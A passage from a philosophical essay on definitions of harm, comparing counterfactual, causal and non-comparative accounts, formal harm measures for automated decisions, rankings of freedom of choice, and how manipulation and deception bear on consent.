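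One solution is to ignore the freak worlds and go by what would have happened in most worlds. Pitcovski and Peet argue that this has strange results when the actual world is the unusual one. Suppose a drug nearly always makes people ill, but by a fluke it cures Ana. Taking it benefited her, because without it she would have stayed as she was. Yet if she had refused it, refusing would have benefited her too, because the drug would almost certainly have made her worse. This result is odd, but easier to accept than the conclusion that hardly any early death definitely harms anyone.

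Option-based definitions have some advantage here. When a landlord locks his lodger in, we can say that she could otherwise have gone to the cinema, though perhaps nobody can say whether she would have enjoyed the film or been hit by a bus on the way. The advantage shrinks over longer periods, because what she would have been able to do next year also depends on how the evening would have gone.

### Causes, conditions and losses

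Causal accounts hold that an event harms someone if it causes them to be in a bad state, whether or not they would have been better off without it. Batman's heart attack, not the cannonball, caused his death, so the heart attack can count as harmful even though he would have died anyway.

If harming someone means causing them to be in a bad state, the definition depends on what makes a state bad. Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* gives counterexamples to several answers. If a bad state is one that is bad in itself, such as pain, killing someone painlessly does no harm. If it is a state worse than the person's previous one, a mother does no harm when she drugs her recovering son so that he stays as ill as he was. Other accounts call a state bad if the person would have been better off not being in it, which brings the counterfactual comparison back in the definition of a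 bad state. Northcott's *Harm and Causation* defines harm as being caused to be worse off, and specifies both what happened and what it is compared with.

This last version has trouble with a case in which a hundred people queue to cure Batman of a disease. The first gives him a pill that works. The last has an equally effective pill that also tastes of strawberries. If Batman hadn't been moderately well after taking a pill, he would have had the strawberry one and been slightly better off. The first person therefore causes a state without which Batman would have been better off, and so counts as harming him. Johansson and Risberg themselves propose that an event harms someone if it adversely affects their well-being. This gives sensible answers in most of these cases, but it leaves "adversely affects" unanalysed, so it can't settle disagreements about whether Batman's change of mind adversely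 affected Robin.

Non-comparative accounts define harm as being in a bad condition. *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (Shiffrin, 2012) argues that comparative accounts can't explain why it usually matters more to prevent harm than to provide an equally large benefit. Rescuers may break an unconscious woman's arm if necessary to save her life, but not to give her a better memory. If they broke it to improve her memory, she could reasonably demand compensation even if she was glad of the improvement.

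Shiffrin suggested in an earlier paper, *Wrongful Life* (1999), that harm consists in conditions that cut people off from their will by making them endure something sharply at odds with what they would reasonably choose. Pain is a harm on this view because the sufferer cannot help attending to it. An amputated leg is also a harm, even when the surgeon was right to amputate. The patient still needs pain relief and an artificial leg, and Shiffrin takes these needs as evidence that the surgeon harmed as well as saved her. Killing an innocent person harms them even if somebody else would have killed them a moment later, so preemption poses no difficulty for this view.

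The non-comparative account is the closest rival to an option-based definition. It ties harm to what people can make of their lives, but pain can count as harm without closing any option. It also inherits a difficulty about victims, because a mouse may have no will for pain to cut it off from. And it excludes some losses. In Unruh's example, a brilliant professor takes a drug that lowers her IQ by a few points. She is still very intelligent, so she isn't in a bad condition, but she seems to have been harmed. Gardner (2014) also finds the account inadequate.

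Unruh's hybrid solution is that someone suffers harm if their life contains ill-being (things that make it go badly) or if they have less well-being than before. The first condition covers a child born with a painful disease, who has never been better off, and the second covers the professor. Robin suffers no harm when Batman keeps the golf clubs, because nothing in Robin's life has got worse.

Unruh also separates whether someone suffers harm from who harmed them. If Al breaks Tim's nose when somebody else would certainly have broken it otherwise, we may argue about Al's responsibility, but Tim's broken nose is still a harm. Unruh suggests that the counterfactual account seems plausible because it captures what we care about when we assign responsibility.

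The separation is useful, but the hybrid account has its own counterexamples. A reply to Unruh listed on PhilPeople raises problems about death and about temporary changes in welfare. A dead man can be worse off than before only if he has some level of well-being, and it is unclear whether he has a low level or none at all. A woman who comes home from a wonderful holiday has less well-being than she had the day before, but she has hardly been harmed.

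### Two definitions for automated decisions

Computer scientists have tried to make definitions of harm precise enough for machines to use. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts with two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who have it. The first cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent recover in all. The second cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. A system that compared only recovery rates could not distinguish the two, but doctors prefer the first because it never kills anyone who would have lived.

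Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual account into a formula that captures this preference:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

Here a is the action taken, x the circumstances and y the actual outcome. ā is the default action, such as giving no treatment. P is the probability, given what actually happened, that the default would have led to outcome y*, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The sum covers all the outcomes the default might have had but counts only those in which the person would have been better off, so gains never cancel harms.

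If surviving is worth 1 and dying is worth 0, the expected harm of a treatment is the probability that it kills a patient who would have lived without it. That is zero for the first treatment and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the second, assuming that the second is as likely to kill people who would have recovered as people who wouldn't. The expected benefits, defined the same way, are 0.3 and 0.4. Subtracting harm from benefit gives 0.3 for both, which is how much each treatment raises the chance of survival. A system that gives harm extra weight will therefore choose the first.

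The extra weight can change decisions considerably. Using a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90 per cent while making the treatment only 2 per cent less effective. They also imagine an assistant that manages Alice's investments and can make a trade certain to earn her another $10. A risk-averse assistant never makes the trade, and if it is risk-averse enough it cancels her investment, because it can't distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. A harm-averse assistant never reduces her expected return.

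They also prove a more general result about any objective that depends only on circumstances, actions and outcomes. As long as outcomes matter to the person in a fairly minimal sense, some change in the environment will lead a system with that objective to choose needlessly harmful actions, even if it retrains after the change. To avoid this, the system needs a model of what would have happened otherwise.

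Such a model is hard to get. If a trial shows only that half of untreated patients and 80 per cent of treated patients survive, the treatment's expected harm could be anything from 0, if everyone who died on the treatment would have died without it, to 0.2, if they would all have lived. No patient can both receive the treatment and go without it, so doctors have to rely on what they know about how the treatment works.

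Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of welfare instead of a default action. On their definition, an event harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than the default.
2. The event, rather than some alternative event, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test for causation lets us hold some facts fixed while we imagine that the event didn't happen. In Batman's case, the cannonball didn't actually kill him. If we hold that fixed and suppose he had no heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. If we take being alive as the default, the heart attack also harmed him.

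Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs, because Robin had no particular reason to expect any and so the default is having none. If Robin were Batman's caddy and received new clubs every season, the default would be higher and Batman would harm him by keeping them. For the same reason, not leaving a tip harms a waiter in the United States but may not in a European country where nobody expects one.

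Beckers and colleagues argue that comparing against a default action gives the wrong answer when a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, Richens and colleagues' formula gives a harm of zero, because the doctor took the default action. Richens and colleagues object in turn that the rival definition counts some harmless acts as harmful, and that nobody could compute it for something like a drug dose, which can take any value in a range.

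A third case concerns a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash, and injures its driver, Bob. If the default is that Bob is uninjured, the car harmed him. But Beckers and colleagues reserve "strict harm" for cases in which the alternative would not have been even worse for the victim. If the car could only hit the fence or carry on, it did not strictly harm Bob. Bob insists that it could also have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If he is right, the car did strictly harm him. The definition doesn't settle this dispute, but it makes clear that the disagreement is about which alternatives were available.

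Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default, and consider this flexibility an advantage. But if the default is whatever a person is entitled to expect, the definition is open to Tahzib's objection to Raz, because it assumes an answer to what people owe each other. If the default is only what usually happens, a waiter whose customers have always cheated him out of his tips is not harmed when the next one does the same.

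### Why losing options usually makes people worse off

Welfare theorists agree that losing options is usually bad, but they think this needs an explanation. Johansson and Risberg count losing one's job as a typical harm because it usually lowers a person's well-being. If the person had nothing to gain by keeping the job, it is less plausible that losing it harmed them.

The simplest explanation is that people use options to get things that are good for them. Often they don't know in advance which option they will need. Suppose the lodger can spend her evenings in several places. On any given evening each place is equally likely to be worth 10 to her or only 2, independently of the others, and she finds out which before she leaves the house. With n places to choose from, her evening is worth on average

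10 − 8 × (½)ⁿ.

Her evenings average 6 with one place, 8 with two, 9 with three and 9.5 with four. Losing one of two places therefore lowers her average by 2, while losing one of four lowers it by only 0.5. Under empowerment, too, losing a single option matters more to people who have few, but here the pattern follows from how good her evenings are. If she already knew that a place would always be dreadful, losing it would not make her evenings any worse.

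These are averages, but on the counterfactual account, harm depends on what actually happens. On an evening when she would have gone to the cinema anyway, closing her sister's door to her does her no harm, although it exposes her to a risk of harm.

Options can also be useful to people who never take them. A carpenter may have no intention of leaving his employer, but if the only other workshop in town closes, his employer can cut his pay without fear of losing him. The carpenter is then worse off because he has lost an option he would not have used. This is much of why it matters that people can leave a job, a landlord or a marriage.

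Valuing options only as a means to welfare doesn't explain every case. Suppose that Foster's Jill would have become a teacher even without the restrictions on women's occupations. A welfare theorist who values options only as a means might have to say that the restrictions did her no harm. But choice itself may be part of welfare, as Wall's view of autonomy and Sen's refined functionings both allow. Jill's life then lacks something good that it would otherwise have had, so on the counterfactual account, the restrictions harmed her. The size of the harm depends on how much choice adds to welfare, and on whether a choice is worth having when nobody would want the alternatives.

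## Options nobody would want

Suppose a prisoner can spend tomorrow in the library, spend it in the workshop, or ask to be executed at dawn. She has every reason to live and would never ask for execution. If the governor removes that option without consulting her, he has harmed her on the plain option view, because she has one option fewer. Her empowerment falls by 0.58 bits, the same amount as if he had closed the library.

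Extra options raise the same problem. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson (2019) quotes Sen's example of someone who can already have a good car and is then offered another much like it, except for a defective gearbox. Sen thought she could reasonably judge her opportunities to be no better or worse than before. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden give a grimmer example, in which a prison stops locking its cells at night but guards will shoot anyone who comes out. The only option the prisoners gain is to leave their cells and be shot.

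The beheading, the faulty car and the walk past the guards are dominated options, because any rational person would rank each of them below another available option. Death isn't always dominated, as DeGrazia and Millum's terminally ill patient shows, but it is for this prisoner. Raz would give her option no weight because it is worthless. A theorist who refuses to judge what options are worth can't give that reason, and a theorem from economics shows what follows from the refusal.

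### Three axioms that force counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank option sets by how much freedom of choice they offer. Write A ≽ B if set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ~ B if the two offer the same amount. Their axioms are:

1. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom: {x} ~ {y}. Someone with one option has no choice, however good the option is.
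2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, doesn't change how they compare: A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}, where neither A nor B contains z.

If the ranking is also transitive, so that A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C, the axioms together make it depend only on the number of options, even though each axiom sounds reasonable.

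The first axiom gives {library} ~ {beheading}. If we add the workshop to both sets, the third axiom gives {library, workshop} ~ {beheading, workshop}. Replacing one option with another therefore never changes how free the prisoner is. We can turn any set into any other set of the same size by replacing one option at a time, so all sets of the same size tie.

For sets of different sizes, the second axiom gives {library, beheading} ≻ {library}. Adding the workshop to both sets gives {library, workshop, beheading} ≻ {library, workshop}. In the same way, adding any option to any set increases freedom. A larger set always ranks above a smaller one, because part of the larger set offers as much freedom as the smaller set, and the remaining options add more.

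Pattanaik and Xu call the result a "naive principle". It implies that the governor's withdrawing the option of beheading leaves the prisoner exactly as free as closing the library would have.

Foster tests which axiom is responsible by weakening them. If the second axiom says only that an extra option never reduces freedom, two rankings are possible. One counts options, and the other treats all sets as equal. The third axiom is also questionable, at least the half about removing options. A slow laptop may be better than one that keeps crashing, but if we add a fast laptop to each set, neither of the old ones matters. The enlarged sets could then tie even though the original ones didn't.

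With the weaker second axiom and without that half of the third, the ranking may also stop counting options at some ceiling. A ceiling of three would be a little like Raz's adequate range, except that any three options would be adequate, including three methods of execution.

All these rankings keep the first axiom, which Foster identifies as the main source of the result. The axiom makes sense if all we know about the options is that they are different, but we usually know much more.

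### Other ways to rank a menu

Suppose Ana likes salmon best, then tomato soup, leek soup and pie, in that order. Other reasonable people order these dishes differently, but nobody would rather eat burnt food than fresh. Four rules rank three menus as follows:

| Menu | Number of dishes | Ana's favourite dish on it | Dishes a reasonable person might choose | Kinds of dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon | 1 | Salmon | 1 | 1 |
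| Tomato soup, leek soup | 2 | Tomato soup | 2 | 1 |
| Pie, burnt pie, burnt salmon | 3 | Pie | 1 | 2 |

Counting the dishes puts the third menu first, the soups second and the salmon last. Judging each menu by its best dish reverses this order. If we count only dishes that a reasonable person might choose, the soups come first and the other two menus tie. If we count kinds of dish, the third menu comes first and the other two tie. If we count only the kinds of dish that a reasonable person might choose, all three menus tie.

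Economists usually judge a set of options by its best member. Foster derives this rule by replacing Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom with one that ranks single options by the person's own preferences, and adjusting the other two. The rule gives the right answer about the beheading and the faulty car. But it implies that Ana loses nothing when a waiter takes the leek soup off the second menu, or even when he takes away every dish except the one she was going to order. A definition of harm based on this rule is hardly different from a welfare view.

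A more generous rule allows for preferences the person might turn out to have. Foster imagines that Jill, the graduate, is unsure whether to teach or become an engineer. One set of careers then gives her at least as much freedom as another if, under every preference she might end up with, its best career is at least as good as the other's. Losing either teaching or engineering reduces her freedom, but losing a career she would never prefer does not. If the first set's best career is better under some of these preferences and the second's is better under others, the rule doesn't rank the sets, so we can't always use it to judge whether she is harmed when she loses some options and gains others.

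In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu give a rule that can compare any two sets of options. It pools the options from both sets, identifies those that would be best on some reasonable preference, and ranks higher the set that contributed more of them. The rule amounts to counting options if every option always passes this test, and to comparing the sets' best members if exactly one option in each set passes.

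However, Puppe and Xu show that their rule can rank sets in a circle. Suppose an aunt offers her niece a week in Rome in May, June or July. The aunt then replaces these trips with a week in Oslo or a week in Bergen. Any of the five trips could be a reasonable person's favourite, so the niece's freedom has fallen from three to two. Next the aunt replaces the Norwegian trips with an open ticket to Rome, valid at any time and for any length of stay. Some people would still prefer Oslo or Bergen, so her freedom falls from two to one. Finally the aunt replaces the ticket with the original three weeks. Nobody would choose a fixed week over the open ticket, so her freedom falls from one to zero. If harm is a loss of freedom on this measure, the aunt has harmed her niece three times and left her with the same options she had at the start.

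Weighting options by diversity gives the right result for the thirty tins of varnish, since another shade of brown adds very little variety. But it gives the wrong result for the beheading. Nothing else the prisoner can do tomorrow is like being beheaded, so removing that option reduces variety more than closing one of two similar workshops would. The rule therefore needs a way to identify which differences are worth having, which again requires a judgement about value.

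### The free insurance policy

Many people who study these rules think that freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, apart from any help it gives people in getting what they want. If so, Jill loses something when her society closes engineering to women, even if she would have become a teacher anyway. Gustafsson argues that this view leads to a contradiction. If freedom of choice has value of this kind, he thinks, five conditions should hold:

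1. If rational people could disagree about which of two options is better, having both offers more valuable freedom than having only one.
2. Adding options that are all dominated by one already available doesn't make the freedom more valuable.
3. Adding options never makes the freedom less valuable.
4. No set with a single option offers more valuable freedom than another, since neither offers any choice.
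5. "At least as valuable" is transitive.

Consider someone deciding whether to buy insurance. Buying it costs money and skipping it is risky, so rational people may disagree about which is better. Then an insurer offers the same policy for free, which any rational person would prefer to both. If ≽ now compares how valuable the freedom is, the conditions give

{free} ~ {buy, skip, free} ≽ {buy, skip} ≻ {buy}.

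The tie on the left follows from the second and third conditions. Buying and skipping are both worse than the free policy, so adding them can't make the freedom more valuable, and adding options can't make it less valuable. The middle step also follows from the third condition, since the larger set adds the free policy to the other two options. The last step is the first condition. By transitivity, {free} ≻ {buy}. But each of these sets contains a single option, so by the fourth condition neither offers more valuable freedom than the other.

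Options that nobody would want are common. Sugden's example is a dental operation that comes in three versions, one painful, one with side effects, and one with neither. Patients can rationally disagree about whether pain or side effects are worse, but any rational patient would prefer the version with neither.

Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice isn't valuable for its own sake, which in effect rejects the first condition. None of the other four implies that one set offers more valuable freedom than another, so they are all true if no set offers valuable freedom. The drawback is that Jill has then lost nothing valuable in itself, and anyone who thinks the restrictions harmed her must point to some other effect they had on her life.

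### What else a defender could give up

Thomas Hurka would reject the second condition. He values agency, understood as making a difference to the world, and someone who chooses the best of ten options also rejects the other nine, which someone with only the best option cannot do. Gustafsson replies with the example of an employee whose boss offers to let her take any lower salary she likes, without pressuring her to accept. She can now reject a great many salaries, but her boss hardly seems to have given her anything worth having.

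He also argues for the condition in two stages. In the first, a person who has one free insurance policy to choose from is offered two more that differ from it only in ways nobody has reason to care about, such as the typeface. This doesn't make the person's freedom more valuable. In the second stage, one of the added policies is given a price and the other loses all its cover, so the person can take the free policy, buy one or have the equivalent of no insurance. Making options worse doesn't make the freedom more valuable either. To resist this argument, Hurka would have to attach value to a choice of typeface or to the deterioration of two good policies. Valuing the choice of typeface is more plausible, but it brings back the problem of the varnish.

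Someone could instead reject the third condition because only options a person could rationally choose contribute to valuable freedom. Choosing whether to buy insurance is a real decision, and the free policy makes it trivial. But suppose the free policy is only slightly better than what the customer would otherwise have chosen. If the lost decision was worth more than this gain, the definition implies that the insurer harmed her by offering her something better and taking nothing away, which is a serious problem for the definition.

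Giving up transitivity would allow circles like the one with the aunt and her trips. Gustafsson points out that "at least as good as" seems to work like "at least as tall as", which is clearly transitive.

That leaves the fourth condition. Sen compared being ordered to read *Cymbeline*, which you would have chosen anyway, with being ordered to read the reminiscences of a matinee idol, which you wouldn't. He thought it absurd to call you equally unfree in both cases. Gustafsson answers that neither order leaves you any choice, so Sen must mean a broader kind of freedom than freedom of choice, one that includes the freedom to lead the life you would choose.

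That may be right about Sen, but a theory of harm can use the broader idea. It needs to say how bad it is to lose options, and nothing forces it to treat all single options alike. A rule from the economist Kenneth Arrow, which Foster describes, shows that the remaining conditions are then consistent. Arrow gives each preference a person might have a probability and works out how good the best member of a set will be on average. Suppose the customer is equally likely to turn out cautious or bold:

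| | Buy | Skip | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she is cautious | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| If she is bold | 4 | 8 | 10 |

On average, {buy} is worth 6 to her, and {buy, skip} is worth 8 because she can wait to see which kind of person she is before choosing. {free} and {buy, skip, free} are both worth 10. The chain from {free} down to {buy} is consistent, because nobody has claimed that {free} and {buy} are equally good. Removing the option to skip lowers the value of her options by 2 if her only other option is to buy the policy, but makes no difference if she can have it free.

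As with the lodger's evenings, an extra option has value here only while the person might still turn out to want it. So this solution to the paradox shows that someone can value unused options without valuing dominated ones, but it doesn't show that Jill lost anything if she was always going to teach.

Jones and Sugden, who proved a similar theorem in 1982, thought that people who value choice care about whether a set of options could satisfy many reasonable preferences and whether it gives people significant decisions to make. The free policy is good by the first standard and bad by the second. Gustafsson replies that the paradox returns when we ask about the overall value of freedom, taking both standards into account. But if the first standard conflicts with the fourth condition and the second with the third, there is little reason to expect a mixture of the two to satisfy all five conditions.

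### Is freedom valuable whatever the options are?

The political philosopher Ian Carter defends the view that even poor options count. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021), he distinguishes the specific value of being free to do a particular thing from the non-specific value of freedom as such. The specific value of being free to use a library depends on what a library is good for. But people also argue about whether a society should give its members more freedom, or equal freedom, without listing everything they would be free to do. Carter thinks this makes sense only if the amount of freedom people have matters, and not just which freedoms they have.

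Carter infers that a measure of freedom must leave out the value of the options. If a measure gives someone more freedom whenever her options get better, it measures how good her options are. Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka concluded that talk of overall freedom is redundant, since one can discuss the value of particular freedoms instead. Carter agrees that this follows from measures based on value, so he prefers to measure, in physical terms, how much action is available to a person. Matthew Kramer starts from the same physical quantity but multiplies it by factors that reflect the worth of what a person can do. Carter objects that these factors mix the two kinds of value again.

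Sugden objects that no way of measuring action is neutral between all ethical views. Carter replies that a measure doesn't have to be. One can have ethical reasons for choosing a physical measure, as long as the measure itself contains no judgements about which actions are good.

Counting options without judging their value lets people recognize a harm even when they don't value what was lost. An official who thinks prayer is a waste of time can still see that an order to demolish a convent leaves the nuns with less they can do. Carter also objects to defining freedom as the absence of rights violations, because liberals then can't use freedom to argue for one set of rights over another. Tahzib raises much the same objection to definitions of harm that assume what people owe each other.

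Carter doesn't offer a definition of harm, and he accepts that specific value matters too. So he could say that the prisoner loses a little freedom when the governor withdraws the option of beheading, but that the loss is unimportant. This leaves open whether the prisoner loses anything valuable at all.

People are usually glad to have more money even before they know what they will buy, and freedom may have non-specific value for a similar reason. But money is worth having because people can spend it on whatever turns out to matter to them, and the option of being beheaded doesn't have that advantage. Carter could answer that the value belongs to a person's freedom as a whole rather than to individual options. We would then need a reason to care about the size of the whole when we know that the added option is useless.

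*The importance of liberty is not in its value* rejects non-specific value, arguing that freedom is needed for valuable actions but adds no value of its own. A pianist locked out of the only room with a piano can no longer play. It is not obvious that losing the freedom to play harms her further. If freedom only enables valuable actions, the governor has taken nothing of value from the prisoner.

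### What people think about extra hospitals

In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,902 people about choices like these. They ran the survey in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read about two identical men, Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who needed minor surgery and four days in hospital. Each man's insurance let him choose from a short list of hospitals with percentage ratings for staff and comfort. The choice would not affect either man's overall health.

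Each participant compared 15 pairs of plans, saying for each pair which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better, all things considered. Ferreira and colleagues count an answer as giving freedom intrinsic value if the participant prefers the plan with more freedom even though its best hospital is no better than the other plan's. On average, about seven of the 15 comparisons allowed such an answer, and participants gave it in 48 per cent of these cases. Of the participants who had at least one such comparison, 85 per cent gave that answer at least once. Of those who had a comparison in which the freer plan's best hospital was worse, a third preferred the freer plan at least once.

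Ferreira and colleagues matched each person's answers to the closest of 23 rules. When judging freedom, 68 per cent of people fitted rules that mainly count options. Only 16 per cent fitted those rules when judging the overall value of the plans, while just over half fitted rules based on the best option or on reasonable preferences. The pattern was similar in every country studied.

In three of the comparisons, one man could choose between two hospitals with ratings of about 70 per cent for staff and 90 per cent for comfort. The other could choose either of these or a third, dominated one. The percentages of participants who gave each answer about the longer list were:

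| Ratings of the extra hospital (staff, comfort) | More freedom | Better plan | Worse plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68, 88 | 66.9 | 40.7 | 14.5 |
| 60, 60 | 63.9 | 35.6 | 18.8 |
| 20, 30 | 55.2 | 24.6 | 27.6 |

Most participants thought that adding even a terrible hospital to a man's plan gave him more freedom, but only a quarter thought it made the plan better. Slightly more than a quarter thought it made the plan worse, perhaps because he might choose the hospital by mistake.

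In the comparison with the terrible hospital, 49 per cent of the relevant answers still count as giving freedom intrinsic value. Some of these came from participants who thought the *shorter* list offered more freedom and was better overall. The totals show that these participants gave at least a quarter of the answers in question, so the 49 per cent is not the share who thought the extra hospital improved the plan.

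The survey also bears on Gustafsson's fourth condition. When each man had only one hospital and one man's was much better, 55 per cent said the men had equal freedom. But 42 per cent said the man with the better hospital had more, so Sen's view of *Cymbeline* is evidently not unusual.

Some participants may have preferred a longer list for practical reasons, such as the chance that the best hospital would be full or far away. Ferreira and colleagues reply that few people would want a hospital as bad as the last one just because it was nearby. That is convincing for the terrible hospital, but less so for the one with ratings of 68 and 88. The researchers also always asked about freedom before asking which plan was better, which may have encouraged people to consider freedom in their answer. And participants were judging plans for other people, with nothing at stake. In a laboratory experiment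 by Fabrice Le Lec and Benoît Tarroux, people choosing for themselves valued a menu less than its best item.

The survey doesn't show that removing a hospital harms a patient, because nobody in the survey lost one. A participant can think Mr Yellow has the better plan without thinking that anyone has harmed Mr Green. Even if Mr Green's insurer had removed a hospital from his list, some people might count this as a harm and others as the loss of a small benefit, depending on what they thought he was entitled to. A majority view wouldn't settle the matter either, because most people could be wrong about what is good for a patient.

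The answers are still evidence of how people use the words. Most respondents count options when they judge how free someone is, much as Pattanaik and Xu's axioms require, but they don't assume that a freer person is better off. A philosopher who defines harm as any loss of freedom can therefore cite common usage to support the claim that the prisoner is less free without the option of being beheaded, but not the claim that the governor harmed her by removing it.

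## Manipulation and consent

A mugger who demands your money or your life leaves you able to keep the money or stay alive, but not both. The philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter explain coercion as the removal of such a combination of actions. Their explanation suits an option-based definition because options are complete alternatives, and the mugger has removed the option of walking home alive with the money. Blackmail works similarly, since the victim can still refuse to pay but can't refuse and keep her secret.

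A theorist who only counts options may conclude that a mugging victim has lost no freedom. Before the threat, she could keep her £50 and walk home, or hand it over and walk home. After it, she could hand it over and walk home, or keep it and be shot. She had two options each time, so on Pattanaik and Xu's ranking she was as free as before. The definition has to give options different weights to explain why this change is so bad for her.

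Bluffs are harder to explain. If the mugger's gun is a toy, the victim could have kept both her money and her life, and she hands over the £50 only because she doesn't know this. The mugger has changed what she believes about her options without changing the options.

Manipulation can work without changing a person's options or her beliefs about them. Suppose a client has £60,000 in a savings account. For several weeks, her financial adviser tells her that she has a better head for money than anyone else he works with, and late at night he sends her stories about people who lost everything when their banks failed. The stories are true, and he never threatens her. Eventually, sleeping badly and eager to deserve his good opinion, she signs the money over to a fund that pays him a large commission and will probably return very little of it. Until she signs, she knows that she can leave the money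 where it is, ring her daughter or consult someone else.

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz argued that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation leaves them in place and perverts how the person makes decisions or comes to want things. Raz thought both invade autonomy, but a definition of harm that mentions only options has no obvious way to include manipulation.

### The fundraiser and the adviser

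Once the client has signed, she has fewer options. She can't mend her roof or help her daughter buy a flat. This loss could count as a harm under an option-based definition if the definition didn't exempt losses people consent to.

The exemption is there for a good reason. Suppose the client's neighbour also has £60,000. A hospice fundraiser politely asks her for a donation, and after thinking about it for a year, she gives the hospice all of the money. The two women had the same options beforehand and have the same options afterwards. If the adviser has harmed the client and the fundraiser hasn't harmed the neighbour, the difference must lie in their consent. So in cases like these, the definition depends almost entirely on what makes consent valid.

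One answer is that consent is valid if the person had an acceptable alternative. The mugger's victim had none, so her consent doesn't count. But the client had several, including doing nothing, so on this view her consent was valid and the adviser did her no harm.

The other answer is that consent is valid only if the person reached the decision without anyone distorting her judgement. That gives the right result for the client. But it means that two people can lose the same options and only one of them be harmed, so harm no longer depends on options alone. McFadzean accepts something like this by treating a change as consensual only if it fits the agent's own interpretive constraints, whether or not the agent has agreed to it.

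It is also unclear whether harm always involves a loss of options, as a defender of the definition might claim. Suppose the adviser never touches the client's savings but frightens her out of spending them. She wants to visit her sister in Canada and can afford to go every summer, but each spring he sends her more stories about ruined pensioners, and she stays at home. After ten years she has more money than when she started and has passed up ten visits, though he never made any of them unavailable. If he has harmed her, people can be harmed without losing any options.

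Defenders of the definition could also drop the exemption and say that consent affects only whether someone has grounds for complaint. The adviser then harms the client, but the fundraiser harms the neighbour just as much. Welfare theorists can separate harm from consent without treating the two cases as equally harmful. They can say that the adviser harmed the client because she will be poorer and more anxious for years, and that the fundraiser harmed the neighbour only if giving the money away made her life worse.

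### What people count as consent

Lawyers and philosophers usually hold that a serious lie makes consent invalid, because people who are wrong about what they are agreeing to can't judge whether it suits them. Roseanna Sommers, in *Commonsense Consent* (2020), tested whether the American public agrees. In each of her stories, someone will agree to a proposal only on a certain condition, and says yes after the other person lies about whether it is met. Respondents rated how far the deceived person had consented, from 0 to 100.

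| What the lie was about | Respondents | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a sexual partner is married | 100 | 77 |
| Whether insurance covers an ankle operation | 97 | 67 |
| What the police are searching for | 58 | 82 |
| The purpose of a research study | 51 | 73 |
| Whether a house for sale has termites | 48 | 73 |

When Sommers gave all five stories to a nationally representative sample, most people again thought the victims had consented. Approval of the lies doesn't explain this, since respondents to the first story rated the liar 13 out of 100 for likeability and his behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness.

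Perhaps they meant only that the victim had said yes. To check, Sommers described a surgeon who fixes a bunion for a patient, Sophia, while she is under anaesthetic for something else. Sophia wants this done only if her insurance will pay. In one version the surgeon admits that it won't, she refuses, and he operates anyway. In the other he lies and she agrees. The average rating for consent was 8 after the refusal and 42, still below the midpoint, after the lie. Respondents also thought the lying surgeon deserved less punishment for operating against Sophia's wishes (5.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.2), so her agreement made a moral difference to them even though it rested on a lie. But when they had to vote as jurors, 60 per cent still found the lying surgeon guilty of battery, compared with 69 per cent for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

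Another experiment compared deception with coercion. In the scenario, Kevin wants to sleep with Ann and either lies to her about being married or threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret of hers. People in a pilot study had judged the lie and the threat about equally wrong, but the average consent rating was 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat. Respondents explained that Ann had a choice when Kevin lied but not when he blackmailed her.

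Ann could technically have refused in both cases, but the blackmail took away her option of refusing while keeping her secret. These respondents therefore seem to have reasoned much as Steiner and Carter do. But lost options don't explain all their judgements. When Sommers added a version in which Kevin buys Ann drinks until she can hardly stand, people rated the sex 3.9 out of 7 for how consensual it was, closer to the 3.2 for blackmail than to the 5.5 for the lie. In that version, Kevin made Ann less able to decide without attaching a penalty to refusing.

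Most people think some lies do defeat consent. When a man got into a woman's bed by pretending to be his twin brother, her boyfriend, the average rating was only 26. Sommers thinks consent fails when a lie changes what kind of act the person is agreeing to, however much the person cares about it. In one of her examples, Brett lets a professor examine him in front of medical students because he wants to be useful. Some respondents read that the professor had lied about whether the students would learn anything new. Others read that he had promised to examine Brett's abdomen and then examined his ears. Respondents thought the lie about learning mattered more to Brett, but that the lie about the body part did more to undermine his consent. Stories about a tattoo and a purchase had similar results, and 604 people took part in total.

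It is hard to say what makes a feature essential to an act without relying on judgements about consent. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, looked for independent evidence in how people describe actions. She considered two linguistic tests, only one of which predicted judgements of consent.

By this standard, the client would probably count as having consented. She knew that she was moving her savings into a fund, and the adviser changed only how she felt about it. Her signature may make matters worse. In four studies of how people respond to contracts formed through fraud, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019, *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*) found that clauses people had not read when signing still affected them, to their detriment, once they discovered the fraud.

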